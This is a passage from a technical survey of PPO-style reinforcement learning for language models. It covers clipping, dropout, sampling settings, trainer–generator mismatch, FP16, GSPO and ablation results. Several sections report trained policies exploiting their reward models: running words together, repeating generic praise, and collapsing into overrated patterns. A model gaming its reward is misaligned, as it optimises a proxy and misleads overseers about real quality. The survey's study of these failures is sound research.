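This adds to the disadvantage unlikely tokens already have because the policy rarely samples them. *DAPO* found that the tokens clipped at the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. It raises the upper limit to 1.28 but keeps the lower one at 0.8, because loosening the lower limit would let training push more tokens' probabilities toward zero. A token whose probability rose by the maximum allowed in every batch would take 22 batches to go from 0.01 to 0.5 under the old upper limit and 16 under the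 new one.

The looser limit slowed entropy collapse and raised the AIME 2024 score from 36% to 38%. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so two points is less than one extra problem solved. The larger comparison in verl's documentation, described earlier, also showed only small gains from a looser upper limit. Asymmetric clipping is easy to add, but the evidence for a large effect on accuracy is weak.

Clipping, unlike a KL penalty, doesn't limit the total distance from the starting model. In the 22-batch example, the token becomes 50 times as likely without any batch exceeding the limit. With a KL penalty at $\beta = 0.05$, sampling it would by then reduce the reward by about 0.2.

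### Dropout

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units on each pass, which helps prevent overfitting in supervised training. In PPO, it distorts the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, because different units are switched off when each probability is computed. The ratio is then no longer 1 before the first update.

Suppose a token had probability 0.50 when the policy sampled it, and the network with dropout now gives it 0.38. The ratio is 0.76. If the text was bad, PPO gives the token no gradient, as if training had already lowered its probability enough. If dropout instead produces 0.62, the ratio is 1.24, and a token in good text gets no gradient. Dropout adds the same noise to the log-ratios in the KL penalty.

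Ziegler and colleagues trained their policy without dropout. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, also did this, and for consistency they turned dropout off in supervised and reward-model training too. Neither group published a comparison with dropout left on, so both rely on the argument above to support this choice.

### Sampling settings in training and testing

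Training improves the average reward of texts sampled in a particular way, and the improvement may not hold when they are sampled differently. Suppose that at every step a policy gives a harmful token a probability of 2% and a good one 98%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 during training reduces the harmful token's chance to about 0.4%, so 68% of 100-token texts avoid it entirely. Most texts then earn high rewards, and training does little to reduce the 2% further. If users sample at a temperature of 1, only 13% of texts avoid the token.

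Greedy decoding can also lose the gain. If training raises a good word's probability from 0.2 to 0.4 while a worse word stays at 0.5, sampled texts improve, but greedy decoding still picks the worse word.

Ziegler and colleagues avoided the temperature problem by building the temperature into the model. They divided the starting model's logits by 0.7 and treated the result as the policy, so generation, updates and the KL penalty all used the same probabilities. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reports that when an informal test left this scaling out of the probability calculation, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

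### Reproducing OpenAI's results

PPO's reputation for being hard to reproduce comes partly from such details. Hugging Face reimplemented OpenAI's 2019 code in PyTorch, a newer software library, and matched its learning curves on the style tasks. One obstacle was Adam, the optimizer, which divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. A small constant $c$ in the denominator prevents division by nearly zero. In TensorFlow, which OpenAI had used, this constant is fixed. PyTorch's version is equivalent to using

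$$c\,\sqrt{1 - \beta_2^{\,t}}$$

at step $t$, where $\beta_2$ sets how slowly the average changes. At the common value of 0.999, PyTorch's constant is only about 3% as large as TensorFlow's at the first step, so early updates can be much larger. The table shows the effect after two epochs of training on the same recorded texts and rewards.

| Measure | OpenAI's TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow's formula in PyTorch |
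|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Approximate KL from the old policy | 0.0004 | 0.0024 | 0.0004 |

The largest ratio was 1.81, so a token can also go well past a limit of 1.2. With the smallest GPT-2 model, both versions of Adam ended with similar performance, but with the much larger GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's version caused spikes in the KL divergence, up to 17.5 in one run. Hugging Face did not reproduce the 2019 summarization results because training was brittle and a run took almost four days.

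Huang and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's 2020 summarization work with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, their best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat the human reference summaries nearly 80% of the time. They list more than 20 implementation details but tested few of them separately.

They did test *reward whitening*, which rescales the rewards in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. It made summaries shorter, and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. Among summaries of similar length, models with and without whitening did about equally well, so the shorter length probably caused the drop in preference.

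The rationale for using separate end-of-text and padding tokens is stronger, but there is no ablation to test it. Many programs use the same token to mark the end of a text and to pad short texts to a common length. Supervised training ignores padding, so with a shared token it also ignores the real end of the text, and the model often doesn't learn to stop. Huang and colleagues used separate tokens, and their trained models learned to end their summaries.

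The reward model also depends on the end-of-text token, because it is trained to score a text only there. In one example, its output was −1.83 two tokens before the end and 0.65 at the end. A summary without this token has no valid score, so the training program assigns it a fixed reward of −1. This discourages unfinished summaries only if finished ones score higher. Huang and colleagues shifted the scores so that human summaries averaged zero, but in two published examples, summaries from a supervised model scored −3.4 and −4.0. A model with scores that low would get a higher reward for leaving its summaries unfinished.

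Two of the one-billion-parameter runs reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85. They earned higher penalized rewards than the other runs, yet GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. One policy had learned to run words together without spaces. Clipping at 0.2 and a KL penalty of 0.05 did not prevent reward exploitation in these runs. The reward model was probably the main weakness, since at this size it agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons.

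### Two programs, two probabilities

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that the ratio could be wrong even without dropout. Most systems generate text with software built for speed, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with separate training software, such as FSDP. The two can give the same token different probabilities even with identical parameters, because they add numbers in different orders and round differently, and the small errors accumulate through the layers.

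This makes training off-policy, meaning that the texts come from a different policy than the one being updated. It is easy to miss because the training software usually recomputes the old probabilities itself. Both halves of PPO's ratio then come from the same program, and the ratio starts at 1 as it should. The probability with which the generator actually drew the token never enters the calculation. The full ratio has two factors:

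$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the trainer's probability and $\mu$ is the generator's, both given the preceding text. PPO clips the factor that measures how far training has moved the policy, but does not correct the other factor, the mismatch between trainer and generator.

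The average mismatch is small, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found tokens on which the two probabilities differed by as much as 1.0, meaning that one program assigned a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0. Small errors also add up over long texts. If the log-ratio of each token varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.01, the total over 10,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 1, so the probabilities of the whole text typically differ by a factor of almost three.

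### Importance correction and numerical precision

Yao and colleagues multiply each token's gradient by the missing factor, capped at a constant $C$ so that a few tokens can't dominate:

$$\min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)},\; C\right)$$

This method is called truncated importance sampling. The workshop paper *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that the method stabilized training even when the generator stored its parameters at very low precision.

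Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that such corrections have other problems. Correcting each token separately leaves the gradient biased, while correcting whole texts makes it noisy and slows training. Common implementations also need an extra pass through the model, which increases training compute by about 25%. Finally, the corrected gradient improves the policy as the trainer computes it, but users will receive texts from the generator.

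Their alternative is to switch the number format from BF16 to FP16. Both programs normally use BF16, a 16-bit format with a wide range but low precision. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. FP16 also has 16 bits but uses more of them for precision, so its next number after 1 is about 1.0010. These finer steps make rounding differences between the two programs smaller.

FP16's drawback is its narrow range, which causes very small gradients to round to zero. The standard remedy is to multiply the loss by a large number before computing gradients, then divide the gradients by the same number. Pretraining had largely moved to BF16 to avoid this complication. Qi and colleagues argue that BF16's wider range matters less in reinforcement learning, which starts from a model whose parameters have already settled into a limited range.

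In their experiments, FP16 made training more stable with several algorithms and model families, but it didn't make the models better before reinforcement learning. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.9% on AIME 2024 in BF16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in FP32, the most precise of the three. These scores support their explanation that FP16 helps by making the sampler and trainer agree more closely.

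### GSPO and expert routing

The mismatch is worst in mixture-of-experts models, where each layer sends a token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. A tiny numerical difference can change which experts the layer selects, and then the output can change a lot. Training updates have the same effect. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, found that after a single update to a 48-layer Qwen model, about 10% of the experts selected for the same text were different.

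Zheng and colleagues, at Alibaba, first dealt with this through *routing replay*. The program records which experts the old policy used and makes the new policy use the same ones when it computes the ratios. Without this, GRPO did not converge when training their model. Other systems replay the generator's choices of experts in the trainer, which reduces the mismatch between the two programs. Replay takes extra memory and communication, and Zheng and colleagues warn that reusing old routes may limit what the model can learn.

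Their new method, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole text:

$$s(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so large deviations on individual tokens partly cancel. GSPO clips $s(\theta)$, which means it keeps or drops whole texts, and it gives every token in a text the same weight. Zheng and colleagues argue that this fits a reward for the whole text, and that a ratio based on one sampled token per position mostly adds noise.

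The limits in the GSPO experiments were 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it. With these limits, the probability of a 1,000-token text can rise by almost 50% before clipping begins. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, yet it reached higher scores with the same computation and didn't need routing replay. Alibaba used it to train its Qwen3 models.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested which part of GSPO matters, using a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model. The learning curves with and without the importance weights mostly overlapped, which suggests that GSPO's benefit comes from clipping. The overlap is to be expected with limits as narrow as Alibaba's, because most texts that are not clipped have weights within a fraction of a percent of 1.

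### Comparisons in 2026

In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the main fixes on three mixture-of-experts models. They trained each model on grade-school mathematics and averaged its accuracy over five benchmarks and three runs. One of the fixes, IcePop, discards tokens whose mismatch ratio falls outside a fixed range.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
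|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact ratio, no cap | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| IcePop | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| GSPO | 28.9% | 36.5% | 69.2% |
| FP16 | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| Calibrated importance sampling | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

FP16 barely helped. Yu and colleagues found that rounding explains the many small disagreements between the sampler and the trainer in these models, while differences in routing greatly enlarge the rare extreme ones. Greater precision doesn't ensure that the two programs use the same experts. However, even the uncorrected models finished above their starting accuracy, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether FP16 can prevent a collapse.

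The last row is their own method. It starts from the observation that the same disagreement changes the ratio more when a token is uncertain. If the trainer's odds for a token are twice the generator's, the ratio is 1.9 for a token with probability 0.1 but only 1.01 for one with probability 0.99. A fixed cap therefore mostly affects uncertain tokens. Calibrated importance sampling uses a cap that depends on the trainer's probability $p$:

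$$1 + 2.3\,(1 - p)$$

The cap is 3.07 at $p = 0.1$ and 1.02 at $p = 0.99$. On the Qwen1.5 model, a fixed cap that affected a similar share of tokens reduced accuracy to 8.9%, so the choice of which tokens to cap matters a great deal. The lead over IcePop is less certain, because it is only 0.4 to 0.9 points and, on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, smaller than the variation between runs.

Asynchronous systems have a further source of mismatch, because the generator keeps using old parameters after the trainer has updated them. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* tested the two sources separately. It trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model on number puzzles for 40 steps, either with a generator at reduced precision or with one that kept its initial parameters throughout. With an ordinary generator, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 46.5%.

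| Correction | Reduced precision | Old parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both of the above | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Score centering corrects a side effect of sampling from the wrong distribution. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over a policy's own samples, so subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't bias the update. When another program generates the samples, the average isn't zero, and it moves the policy toward that program's distribution after promising prefixes and away from it after poor ones. Score centering subtracts this average at every position.

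That was enough at reduced precision, where the mismatch stayed about the same size throughout training. When the sampler used old parameters, each biased update increased the mismatch, which made the next update more biased. Importance weights slowed this process but became unreliable as the mismatch grew. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, a few large importance weights began to dominate after 11 steps.

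PPO's complete failure with old parameters depended on how the paper set it up. The ratio compared the trainer with its own state just before each batch, so it didn't include the trainer's growing distance from the generator. In earlier experiments by Marek and Ryabinin, PPO still worked with an outdated generator, and *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* attributes the difference to which parameters the trainer is compared against. Its own method clips the ratio measured against the generator's parameters and updates the generator when the importance weights become too uneven. On the small model, this reached 31.7%, no better than combining the two existing corrections. On the larger model, updating the generator prevented collapses that clipping alone did not prevent.

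## Experiments that remove one fix at a time

Most of the fixes described so far come from papers that tested a new method against a baseline the researchers chose. An *ablation* tests the parts of a single system. Researchers train the full system, train it again under the same conditions with one part removed or changed, and attribute the difference in results to that part.

The effect of removing a fix depends on what else the system contains. Suppose a system with neither of two fixes scores 50, and either fix prevents a collapse and raises the score to 60, with no further gain from using both. Adding either fix alone gains 10 points, but removing either one from the full system doesn't lower the score. Fixes can also depend on each other. In the VAPO experiments, the separate drops in score from removing value pretraining, decoupled GAE and the length adjustment add up to 91 points,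 although the complete method scored only 55 points more than standard PPO.

Comparing fixes across papers is even harder, because the papers use different models, rewards and amounts of tuning. In *LLMZero* (2026), a language-model agent searches for a better way to run GRPO. The default settings reached a test accuracy of 44.0%, and the best strategy the agent found reached 61.5%. That gap is larger than most reported differences between algorithms, so a new method can score higher simply because its inventors tuned it and left the baseline at its defaults. Rankings can also change with the random seed. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model with several methods, using three seeds for each. The same method came first with every seed, but GRPO came second with only two of them.

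### The GRUE benchmark

Ramamurthy and colleagues ran the most comprehensive early comparison. Their library, RL4LMs, trains language models with several reinforcement learning algorithms, and their benchmark, GRUE (General Reinforced-language Understanding Evaluation), contains seven text-generation tasks. The experiments used GPT-2 (117 million parameters) to continue film reviews and T5 (220 million parameters) for the other six tasks.

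Each run was trained on one reward but evaluated on several measures. Some measured success at the task, such as whether a sentence used all the required words, and others measured how natural the text was. A policy that exploited one metric would therefore tend to do worse on others. For five of the tasks, three people also rated each sampled text for quality and fluency.

Ramamurthy and colleagues left REINFORCE out of the comparison because earlier work had convinced them that PPO was strictly better. Ahmadian and colleagues later found the opposite for models trained on human preferences.

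### Film reviews

The most detailed ablations used the film-review task from the NLPO experiments. The standard run started from pretrained GPT-2 and used PPO with a KL penalty and discounting. The scores in the table are averages over five runs. Lower perplexity means more natural text.

| Version | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| Supervised training only | 0.539 | 35.5 |
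| PPO | 0.602 | 33.8 |
| PPO without the KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 |
| PPO without discounting | 0.651 | 41.0 |
| Supervised start, then PPO | 0.626 | 35.0 |
| Supervised start, then PPO without the KL penalty | 0.796 | 42.9 |

Removing the KL penalty produced by far the highest sentiment score but made the model worse. It learned to write phrases such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" whatever the review was about. Its texts also became more alike, and the number of two-word sequences that occurred only once across all of them fell by 31%.

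Without the KL penalty, human raters' average rating for sentiment rose from 3.58 to 4.36, while their average rating for coherence fell from 3.46 to 3.16. The texts had become more positive, as the classifier's scores indicated, but a good continuation also has to follow from the review so far, and the reward didn't measure that. A researcher who looked only at the sentiment score would conclude that the penalty was harmful.

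None of the other fixes in these experiments replaced the penalty. Without it, training from a supervised start still led to a perplexity of 42.9, and NLPO reached a sentiment score of 0.858 with a perplexity of 41.4. NLPO's mask had also made only a small difference in the earlier sweep.

Removing discounting worsened perplexity from 33.5, with a discount factor of 0.95, to 41.0. Sentiment rose from 0.605 to 0.651, but this gain is uncertain because the undiscounted runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Unlike the policy without a KL penalty, the undiscounted policy kept its variety, using slightly more one-off word pairs than the discounted policy.

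With a discount factor of 0.95, the first of 48 tokens receives only about 9% of the final reward, while the KL penalty on that token still applies in full. Discounting may therefore have helped partly by making the penalty stronger relative to the reward, although the controller that adjusts the penalty should have offset some of this. A factor of 0.5 was too low, and sentiment reached only 0.511. Even a factor of 0.95 doesn't work for reasoning models, because their answers are far too long.

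The supervised start made little difference on this task. It raised sentiment by 0.024 and made the text slightly less natural. GPT-2 could already continue a film review, so PPO had reasonable texts to reinforce without the supervised start.

PPO also needed less labeled data for its reward than one might expect. With a reward classifier trained on 2,000 labeled reviews instead of 20,000, it still reached a sentiment score of 0.598, as measured by the classifier trained on all 20,000, compared with 0.539 for supervised training on 10,000 positive reviews.

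Ramamurthy and colleagues describe two more settings as critical but give no scores for them. The training loss often diverged when dropout was on, which supports Ziegler and colleagues' decision to turn it off. Models also had to sample the same way during training and testing. Otherwise they earned high rewards in training but did poorly on the test metrics, particularly in translation.

### Tasks that needed a supervised start

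On other tasks, the supervised start was essential. The table gives the conclusions that Ramamurthy and colleagues drew from automated metrics.

| Task | Needed a supervised start | Reinforcement learning alone beat supervised training | The combination beat supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | No | Yes | Yes |
| CommonGen (sentences from given concepts) | Yes | No | Yes |
| News summaries | No | No | Yes |
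| ToTTo (descriptions of tables) | Yes | No | Yes |
| English–German translation | No | No | Yes |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Everyday dialogue | No | Yes | No |

The paper's text presents reinforcement learning on news summaries as more successful than its table shows. The combination also did less well with human raters than on the metrics. Raters preferred it to supervised training on three of the five tasks they judged, and CommonGen was not one of the three.

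Razin and colleagues found that many prompts in NarrativeQA and ToTTo had low, nearly constant rewards, so part of the explanation is probably that PPO had little gradient to learn from. Ramamurthy and colleagues point to another problem, which is that the KL penalty can keep the policy close to bad text when the pretrained model is poor at a task. On CommonGen and ToTTo, policies without a supervised start learned to repeat parts of the input.

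On CommonGen, PPO did much worse without a supervised start. The pretrained T5 model scored 6.2 on CIDEr, the word-overlap metric, and PPO alone raised that to between 6.6 and 9.2, depending on which of six metrics supplied the reward. Supervised training alone scored 16.4, and adding PPO to it gave between 15.5 and 16.8. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from supervised training, and with some rewards PPO lowered the score slightly.

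This comparison changes several things at once. The supervised model is both the starting point and the reference for the KL penalty, so it is unclear from the scores which role matters more. An experiment could separate the two by starting from the supervised model but computing the KL penalty against the pretrained one. The runs without a supervised start also trained for twice as many steps, used a looser KL target, and had an extra penalty for copying phrases from the prompt, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

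Changing the reward had a smaller effect. For CommonGen, Ramamurthy and colleagues trained a reward model on people's choices between the two sentences in each of 417 pairs. They then compared a policy trained with this reward model to one trained with METEOR, another metric based on matching words. Both policies began with supervised training. People preferred the sentences from the reward-model policy 682 times and those from the METEOR policy 587 times, a modest but statistically significant difference.

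### PPO for a chat model

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) studied PPO on a larger model, with a reward model trained on human preferences. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Chinese version of LLaMA on a million instruction examples, then trained it with PPO to be helpful and harmless.

With plain PPO, the training loss converged and the reward kept rising, but people and GPT-4 did not find the answers any better. The policy had settled into a few patterns that the reward model scored too highly, which Zheng and colleagues call pattern collapse. Its answers grew longer and its KL divergence from the supervised model increased. Its perplexity on its own answers fell, which means it assigned their tokens higher probability on average. The film-review experiments instead measured perplexity with a separate model, and there a rise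 was the warning sign.

Zheng and colleagues recommend watching length, KL divergence and perplexity instead of the reward. *LLMZero* gives some support for this. When its agent could use only the reward and not diagnostics such as KL divergence, entropy and answer length, final accuracy fell from 61.5% to 49.5%.

They then tested common modifications to PPO:

- **KL penalty:** A coefficient of 0.05 kept training stable for much longer. Higher coefficients kept the policy closer to the supervised model and led to lower rewards.
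- **Entropy bonus:** This also gave lasting stability, but only with careful settings. Changing one clipping threshold by 10% made the runs fail.
- **Reward scaling:** Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation made no real difference, and the policy still collapsed.
- **Reward normalization and clipping:** Centering the rewards and cutting off extreme values steadied training for a while. The warning signs kept rising slowly, which suggested a later collapse.
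- **PPO's clipping limit:** Different values had little effect, and none gave the stability of the KL penalty.
- **Gradient clipping:** Limiting the overall size of each update made no visible difference.

The results fit with PPO's clipping, which limits each update but not the total drift. Anthropic had earlier seen no significant effect from a KL penalty, but its coefficient was only 0.001, so the two groups may disagree because their penalties differed in strength. A coefficient of 0.05 is higher than the range that worked best for InstructGPT.

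The choice of starting model was crucial. PPO failed when applied directly to the pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning, and severely damaged the model's ability to write. DeepSeek later succeeded without supervised fine-tuning, but it used a model almost a hundred times as large and a program that checked answers.

The critic's starting point mattered much less. Initializing the critic from the reward model or from the supervised model gave similar final results, though training the critic alone beforehand made the early stages steadier. But Yuan and colleagues found that initializing the critic from the reward model contributed to a collapse on long mathematics answers. Chat answers are shorter, so errors in the critic's early predictions build up over fewer tokens.

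The evidence is mainly training curves, and most experiments used a subset of the Chinese data. Zheng and colleagues stopped many runs once they had seen enough to compare the methods, and they acknowledge that they aimed for stability more than for the best final model. Their ranking is therefore useful evidence of which changes prevent collapse, but weak evidence of how good the resulting answers are.

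### Higher ceilings and faster training

In the reasoning-model experiments of 2025, researchers had much more computation and a different question. A change might make a model better in the end, or it might only get the model to the same place sooner, and a short experiment can't distinguish the two. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* separates these effects by fitting a curve to accuracy on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems:

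$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the accuracy after computation $C$, and $R_0$ is the accuracy at the start. $A$ is the accuracy ceiling the run would eventually approach. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed for half the gain, and $B$ sets how steeply accuracy rises.

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Its first round changed one part of a GRPO-like baseline at a time, and each run took about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. The researchers then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested it by returning one part at a time to its baseline version. Each of these runs took 16,000 GPU-hours. All used an eight-billion-parameter model that had already received supervised training on reasoning examples.

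The two directions gave noticeably different answers:

| Choice | Change to the baseline | Return to the baseline version in ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit precision in the output layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | Little difference |
| CISPO loss in place of DAPO's | Much higher ceiling | Similar ceiling, but $B$ fell from 2.01 to 1.77 |

The higher precision reduces disagreements between the program that generates texts and the one that trains on them. CISPO uses the REINFORCE gradient with a capped importance weight, so a token whose ratio passes the cap still contributes to the update, whereas DAPO's clipping can remove its gradient entirely. The precision fix helped the baseline more than it helped ScaleRL, so for these two fixes at least, one partly made up for the lack of the other. This may be because, as the study suggests, losses like those of GRPO and DAPO are more sensitive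 to numerical errors.

The drop in $B$ has a modest practical effect. If both versions had the same midpoint, the one with DAPO's loss would need about 16% more computation to reach 90% of the possible gain. CISPO was also less sensitive to its clipping setting, so it needed less tuning.

Other choices had little effect on the ceiling even in the first round. Three ways of normalizing advantages performed about the same, including one that did not divide by the standard deviation. Running the generators continuously and sending them new parameters as soon as those were ready mainly made training more efficient, because fewer machines sat idle.

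Raising the length limit from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 and using larger batches both slowed early progress but raised the level at which performance plateaued. A short ablation could easily have rejected both changes. Short tests could also miss failures, since the baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of its answers were reaching the length limit.

The researchers trained the finished recipe three times and concluded that differences in the ceiling of less than about 0.02 may be noise. Higher precision raised the baseline's ceiling by well over that margin, while most of the differences in the second round were in speed. On a larger mixture-of-experts model, removing the higher precision did make ScaleRL worse, so a part that seems redundant on one model may be needed on another.

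The study can't show which of the older fixes matter. Its baseline had no KL penalty or critic, and every run included supervised training, so it tested refinements to a system that already worked.

### Results that reverse between models

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, asked why papers on reasoning models give conflicting advice. They tested common techniques in a single codebase on the base and aligned versions of Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters. The aligned versions had already gone through further training. They trained the models on sets of 5,000 easy, medium or hard mathematics problems and evaluated them on six mathematics benchmarks.

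Several techniques helped in one setting and did nothing or caused harm in another:

| Technique | Where it helped | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Omitting the division by the standard deviation | Easy problems | Hard problems, where it made little difference |
| Loosening the upper clipping limit | Aligned models | Base models, where it sometimes lowered accuracy |
| Giving every token equal weight in the loss | Base models | Aligned models, which did better with equal weight for every answer |
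| Ignoring answers cut off at the length limit | A limit of 8,000 tokens | A limit of 20,000 tokens |

Dividing by the standard deviation did harm on easy problems because nearly all answers soon became correct, so the rewards barely varied. On hard problems, the rewards kept varying. The larger study used a different mixture of problems, which may be why it found no important difference between the normalization methods.

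Whether raising the clipping limit helped depended on how much the policy was changing. In the base models, only about 0.3% of token ratios reached the limit, so raising it could hardly help. In the aligned models, the usual limit of 1.2 often clipped words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which can start a new line of reasoning. Raising it to 1.28 mostly shifted the clipping to common words such as "is" and "the". The best limit was 1.32, the highest value tested, for the four-billion-parameter model and 1.28 for the larger one.

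The two studies disagree about how to average the loss. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* got its highest ceiling by giving each prompt equal weight and each token equal weight within a prompt, even though its model had already been through supervised training. Liu and colleagues found that aligned models did better when each answer had equal weight. The studies used different models, data and amounts of computation, so neither result is a safe general rule.

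Liu and colleagues also tested Lite PPO, which uses PPO's loss without a critic and adds only two techniques. One subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, and the other gives every token equal weight. Lite PPO outperformed both GRPO and DAPO in their experiments, which suggests that some parts of the longer recipes are unnecessary for base models of the size they tested. Aligned models began with much higher accuracy and gained only about two points from further training.

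### Smaller tests in 2026

Later tests also suggest that the choice between similar algorithms matters little once the starting model is strong. *Logics-STEM* (2026) compared the GRPO and DAPO losses on an eight-billion-parameter model after supervised training. GRPO scored higher on AIME 2024 (91.5% to 90.8%), and DAPO scored higher on AIME 2025 (85.6% to 83.5%). DAPO's largest lead was 3.3 points on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition. The two were within half a point on the three broader science benchmarks. The developers chose DAPO, but these scores alone are a weak reason to prefer it.

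*Select and Improve* (2026) varied the settings of GRPO on a small artificial task, arithmetic modulo 11. For all three kinds of reasoning model in the study, a KL coefficient of 0.05 and groups of eight answers gave essentially the highest reward during training of the values tested. This is an exception to the trend of dropping the KL penalty when a program can check the answers, though the task is far simpler than ordinary mathematics problems.

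The main ablations give the following results. Where researchers tested a fix by adding it, the table describes the version without it.

| Fix | Setting | Effect when removed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Film reviews, GPT-2 | Sentiment rose from 0.602 to 0.838, perplexity from 33.8 to 41.9 | Ramamurthy and colleagues |
| KL penalty | Chat, 7 billion parameters | Policy collapsed into overrated patterns | Zheng and colleagues |
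| Supervised start | Film reviews, GPT-2 | Sentiment fell from 0.626 to 0.602 | Ramamurthy and colleagues |
| Supervised start | CommonGen, T5 | CIDEr fell from 15.5–16.8 to 6.6–9.2 | Ramamurthy and colleagues |
| Supervised start | Chat, 7 billion parameters | Training failed | Zheng and colleagues |
| Discounting | Film reviews, GPT-2 | Perplexity rose from 33.5 to 41.0 | Ramamurthy and colleagues |
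| Turning dropout off | GRUE tasks | Training loss often diverged | Ramamurthy and colleagues |
| Separate value network | Summaries | Lower reward | Stiennon and colleagues |
| Critic pretraining | Long mathematics answers, 32 billion parameters | AIME score fell from 60 to 11 | VAPO |
| 32-bit output layer | Mathematics, GRPO-like baseline | Ceiling fell from 0.61 to 0.52 | *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* |
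| 32-bit output layer | Mathematics, ScaleRL | Little difference | *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* |
| Looser upper clipping limit | Mathematics, aligned Qwen3 models | Faster loss of entropy and lower accuracy | Liu and colleagues |
| Looser upper clipping limit | Mathematics, base Qwen3 models | Little change, sometimes higher accuracy | Liu and colleagues |
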